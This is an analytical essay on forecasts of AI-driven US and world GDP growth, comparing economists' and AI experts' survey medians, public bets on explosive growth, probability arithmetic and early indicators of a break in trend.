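| Forecaster | Group | Growth | Kind of statement |
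|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton | Economists | 0.15 points a year from AI | Baseline |
| Goldman Sachs | Economists | 1.5 points a year from AI | Conditional on widespread adoption |
| Levanon | Economists | 3–4% a year | Conditional on no recession |
| Moll and Imas | Economists | 4–5% a year | Baseline, with no claim to be a forecast |
| Korinek and Suh | Economists | 18% a year | Scenario |
| Epoch AI (GATE) | AI researchers and economists | 30% a year by 2035 | Scenario |
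| Amodei | AI company | 10–15% a year | Scenario |
| Clark | AI company | GDP of $44 trillion by 2030 | Scenario |
| Douglas | AI company | Doublings in the 2030s | Prediction without a probability |

### What the 2026 surveys found

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people for both a baseline and a conditional forecast. Their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest in AI policy.

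The table gives median forecasts of annual US GDP growth. The conditional forecasts assume a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do.

| | Baseline, 2025–2029 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | Baseline, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
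| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and the superforecasters 12.6 percent. But even if the economists were certain of rapid progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2020s would rise by only 0.8 points. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are a better test, because AI that reaches these abilities in 2030 has little time to affect growth in the late 2020s. Under the rapid scenario, the economists expect growth of only 3.5 percent in 2045–2049, below the baseline that the sceptics Moll and Imas suggest.

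The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons. They expect slow and uneven adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some also point out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

Cunningham argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. But Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement about long-run growth remains when everyone assumes the same AI progress. Their evidence is stronger because they asked each person about both AI progress and growth. However, only 27 of the respondents worked at AI companies, so the survey may largely miss the people whose forecasts Cunningham had in mind.

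The survey is also poorly suited to finding a second peak. Its main results are medians, which do not show views held only by a minority. Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts into one distribution for each group, but capped growth at 10 percent to stop extreme answers from dominating the measure of spread. The AI experts' 90th percentile reached this cap. In the invented example, the same cap would lower the mean from 5.4 to 2.9 percent.

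The respondents may have underestimated how fast AI will improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to raise the 14 percent, but a much weaker reason to raise the growth expected from rapid progress, because Todd scored forecasts of AI's abilities, not of its economic effects.

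*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a separate series of surveys in which experts expected GDP growth in advanced economies to double if AI progress is rapid. This forecast is also conditional. The institute asked about global catastrophes in the previous round, so readers can't simply combine the good and bad outcomes into one distribution.

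### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. They ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then convert the answer into a growth rate.

| Income in 15 years | Growth a year | Income in 30 years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.7% | 4 times |
| 10 times today's | 16.6% | 100 times |

This is a useful check on casual claims of 15 percent growth. But it applies to sustained growth, and a technology leap may raise growth only briefly. If, over 15 years, output grows by 15 percent in one year and by 2 percent in each of the others, it ends up 52 percent higher, an average of 2.8 percent a year.

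Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. They argue that double-digit growth in practice needs five things to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
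- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The conditions on automation speed and spending are the most convincing, because they put the weak-links argument in practical terms. The condition on research seems unnecessary, because growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model exceeds 30 percent without technological progress if AI workers are cheap enough. Cyberattacks would also have to keep getting worse to hold growth down, because a constant yearly loss only lowers the level of output, as climate damages do in DICE.

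If the five listed conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, the chance that all five hold would be 17 percent. Without the research condition, it would be 24 percent. The conditions probably aren't independent, since AI that could do most research could also do a lot of other work, which raises the chance that all five hold.

### The bet

Moll has also bet on this view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho made two larger bets at the same odds, against Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level from a year or more earlier.

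At four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Presumably MacAskill puts the chance above that and Moll puts it below.

The bet's terms are better than those of most growth forecasts. They exclude rebounds, as does Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. After a 40 percent collapse, for example, an economy that regained its old size in five years would grow by almost 11 percent a year, but people would on average be no richer than before the collapse. The terms also count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

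Small differences in the measure can decide whether growth reaches a bet's threshold. GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the fastest year of the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, but GDP per person would fall short of the 15 percent threshold if the population grew by more than about 0.35 percent that year. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes another bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which Barnett wins if total world output rises 30 percent above its previous peak by 2043. He can also win if world energy use rises by that much.

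### The case for faster growth

Shenk explains well why Korinek takes fast growth seriously. Acemoglu divides work into easy tasks, where success is simple to check, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class. Korinek sees a continuous range of difficulty, so if AI keeps improving, it eventually reaches the hard tasks too. Shenk's evidence from May 2026 partly supports both views, since AI passed medical and legal exams but struggled to fold laundry.

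AI might also speed up its own adoption by doing compliance work and preparing applications to regulators. Electricity couldn't do this, so the decades it took to spread are a weaker guide to how long AI will take. There will still be a delay, because courts, medical boards and legislatures have to decide.

The strongest reply to sceptics, who often cite 150 years of steady growth, is that no machine in that time could replace people across most of the economy. The record is therefore good evidence only about new technologies that leave labour scarce, and advanced AI might not. Jones, who expects weak links to slow growth, still calls an acceleration "distinctly possible".

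Even people who take explosive growth seriously disagree about its timing. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. An intelligence explosion here means AI that is more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is compatible with several years of slow growth followed by very fast growth. An average growth rate to 2035 could not show that pattern.

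### Why the two camps don't converge

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 attempt to settle the question by argument. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, and rewarded them for explaining their reasoning and predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent.

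A follow-up brought together 22 people with opposing views. Each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides, which rightly leave people close to the beliefs they started with. Economic models don't help much, because the same model can produce explosive or ordinary growth depending on its assumptions. Suppose two people put the probability of explosive growth at 2.5 and 25 percent, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. They should move to 4.9 and 40 percent, so the gap between them in percentage points grows even though both have updated correctly. To get from 2.5 percent to even odds, the sceptic would need evidence 39 times as likely if explosive growth is coming.

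This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit everything. The superforecasters did change their minds after reading the other side's case, but they moved away from it, halving their estimate. They may have been responding more to each other than to the AI experts.

The tournament also helps explain the 2026 survey, in which economists, AI experts and superforecasters all had a median growth forecast of 2.5 percent for the late 2020s. People can agree on the most likely growth rate and still differ tenfold on the chance of a break from trend.

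### How to report the forecast

A forecaster should therefore give the probability of a break separately from the growth expected if one happens. Readers easily miss one part of a two-part forecast. For example, the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) presents Jones's essay as a case for modest effects for a decade or two, and anyone who reads only the blog would miss the acceleration he considers possible afterwards.

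The probability of a break also needs a date. In April 2026, the forecasting site Mantic gave an 86 percent chance that US GDP in February 2029 would be between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its level three years earlier. The table converts this forecast and the other break probabilities to constant yearly hazard rates.

| Event | Chance | Deadline | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth above 15% (superforecasters, 2022) | 2.5% | 2100 | 0.03% |
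| World growth above 15% (AI experts, 2022) | 25% | 2100 | 0.4% |
| US GDP per person 15% above its peak (break-even odds of the bet) | 20% | End of 2033 | 3% |
| US GDP outside Mantic's range | 14% | February 2029 | 5% |
| Intelligence explosion (Erdil) | 20% | Start of 2029 | 11% |

The bet's break-even odds of 20 percent imply a yearly risk about eight times as high as the AI experts' 25 percent forecast from 2022, because the bet covers a much shorter period. The comparison is rough, since the events differ and the hazard rate for AI is unlikely to be constant.

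Forecasters should also report both total output and output per person. Suppose the 40 percent fall in output in the invented example came entirely from deaths and left all capital intact. With a capital exponent of one third, 54 percent of people would have died, and output per survivor would be 29 percent higher. A forecast of GDP per person alone would make the disaster look like a boom. In the model, the fast-growth side could win Moll's bet if a catastrophe killed 34 percent of Americans. The real economy would probably be too disrupted for that to happen, as it was after the Black Death.

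Forecasters should include disasters or say that they have left them out. Some economists in the 2026 survey mentioned war, social collapse and extinction in their reasoning, but the median 10th-percentile forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 1 percent a year, even with rapid AI progress. If they put the chance of collapse below 10 percent, that figure would not reflect it.

Bets differ in how they count a disaster. If AI wrecked the US economy, Moll's side would win, just as it would if nothing unusual happened. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if AI changes the world economy dramatically in either direction. This is a better test of whether a break is coming, but it doesn't show which kind. Mantic's range has the same problem, because its 14 percent covers both a boom and a collapse. No bet can reveal much about the chance of extinction,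 because nobody would be alive to settle it.

A financial bust is a milder risk that also belongs on this list. The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey most often expect the next recession in 2029 or later, and they name a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause. Levanon's forecast of 3 to 4 percent assumes no recession before 2032, so comparing it with a baseline requires a probability for that assumption.

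### Early signs of a break

The table lists indicators that could help to distinguish a slow rise from a break.

| Indicator | Latest value | What would suggest a break |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | TFP grew by 0.3% in 2025 | Labour productivity grows by more than 8% in a year |
| Firms using AI | About a quarter of US firms, December 2026 | Rapid adoption in health care and other regulated work |
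| Wage gaps between occupations | Not narrowing, May 2026 | They narrow faster than retraining could explain |
| Patents per US researcher | No clear change, May 2026 | Research output rises with computing power instead of staff |
| AI investment | Added 1.39 points to US growth in the year to September 2026 | Nothing by itself |

The productivity threshold comes from Mantic, which gave a 22 percent chance that productivity would grow by more than 8 percent in one year, or by 20 percent over three years, before February 2029. The signs for adoption, wages and research follow Shenk, who judged in May 2026 that the sceptics were "winning on points".

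The investment figure, which EconoTimes takes from Business Today, is the easiest to misread because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them later makes anyone more productive. The St. Louis Fed's experiment showed that spending can follow the same path before a real leap as before a disappointment. Productivity figures can also mislead. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points out that the recent improvement in US productivity began well before most people used AI.

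Research is probably the most informative row, because automated research can change long-run growth. The evidence has also changed fastest there. Moll and Imas wrote in September 2026 that an explosion in AI's abilities was already happening, citing OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. However, mathematics needs no laboratories or clinical trials, so similar progress in drug development or engineering would be much stronger evidence of a coming break in GDP.

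Ordinary economic data is only weak evidence that no break is coming. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a break by 2033 at 20 percent, and thinks flat productivity through 2026 has a 95 percent chance if no break is coming and an 80 percent chance if one is. Seeing flat productivity should then lower the forecast only to about 17 percent.

GDP data would give little warning of a break in growth, though they would confirm a large one quickly. One extra percentage point of growth takes about twelve years to detect, as in the slow-adoption example, while three extra points take about two years. A jump to 15 percent growth would be obvious within a year, but by then it would be too late to prepare.
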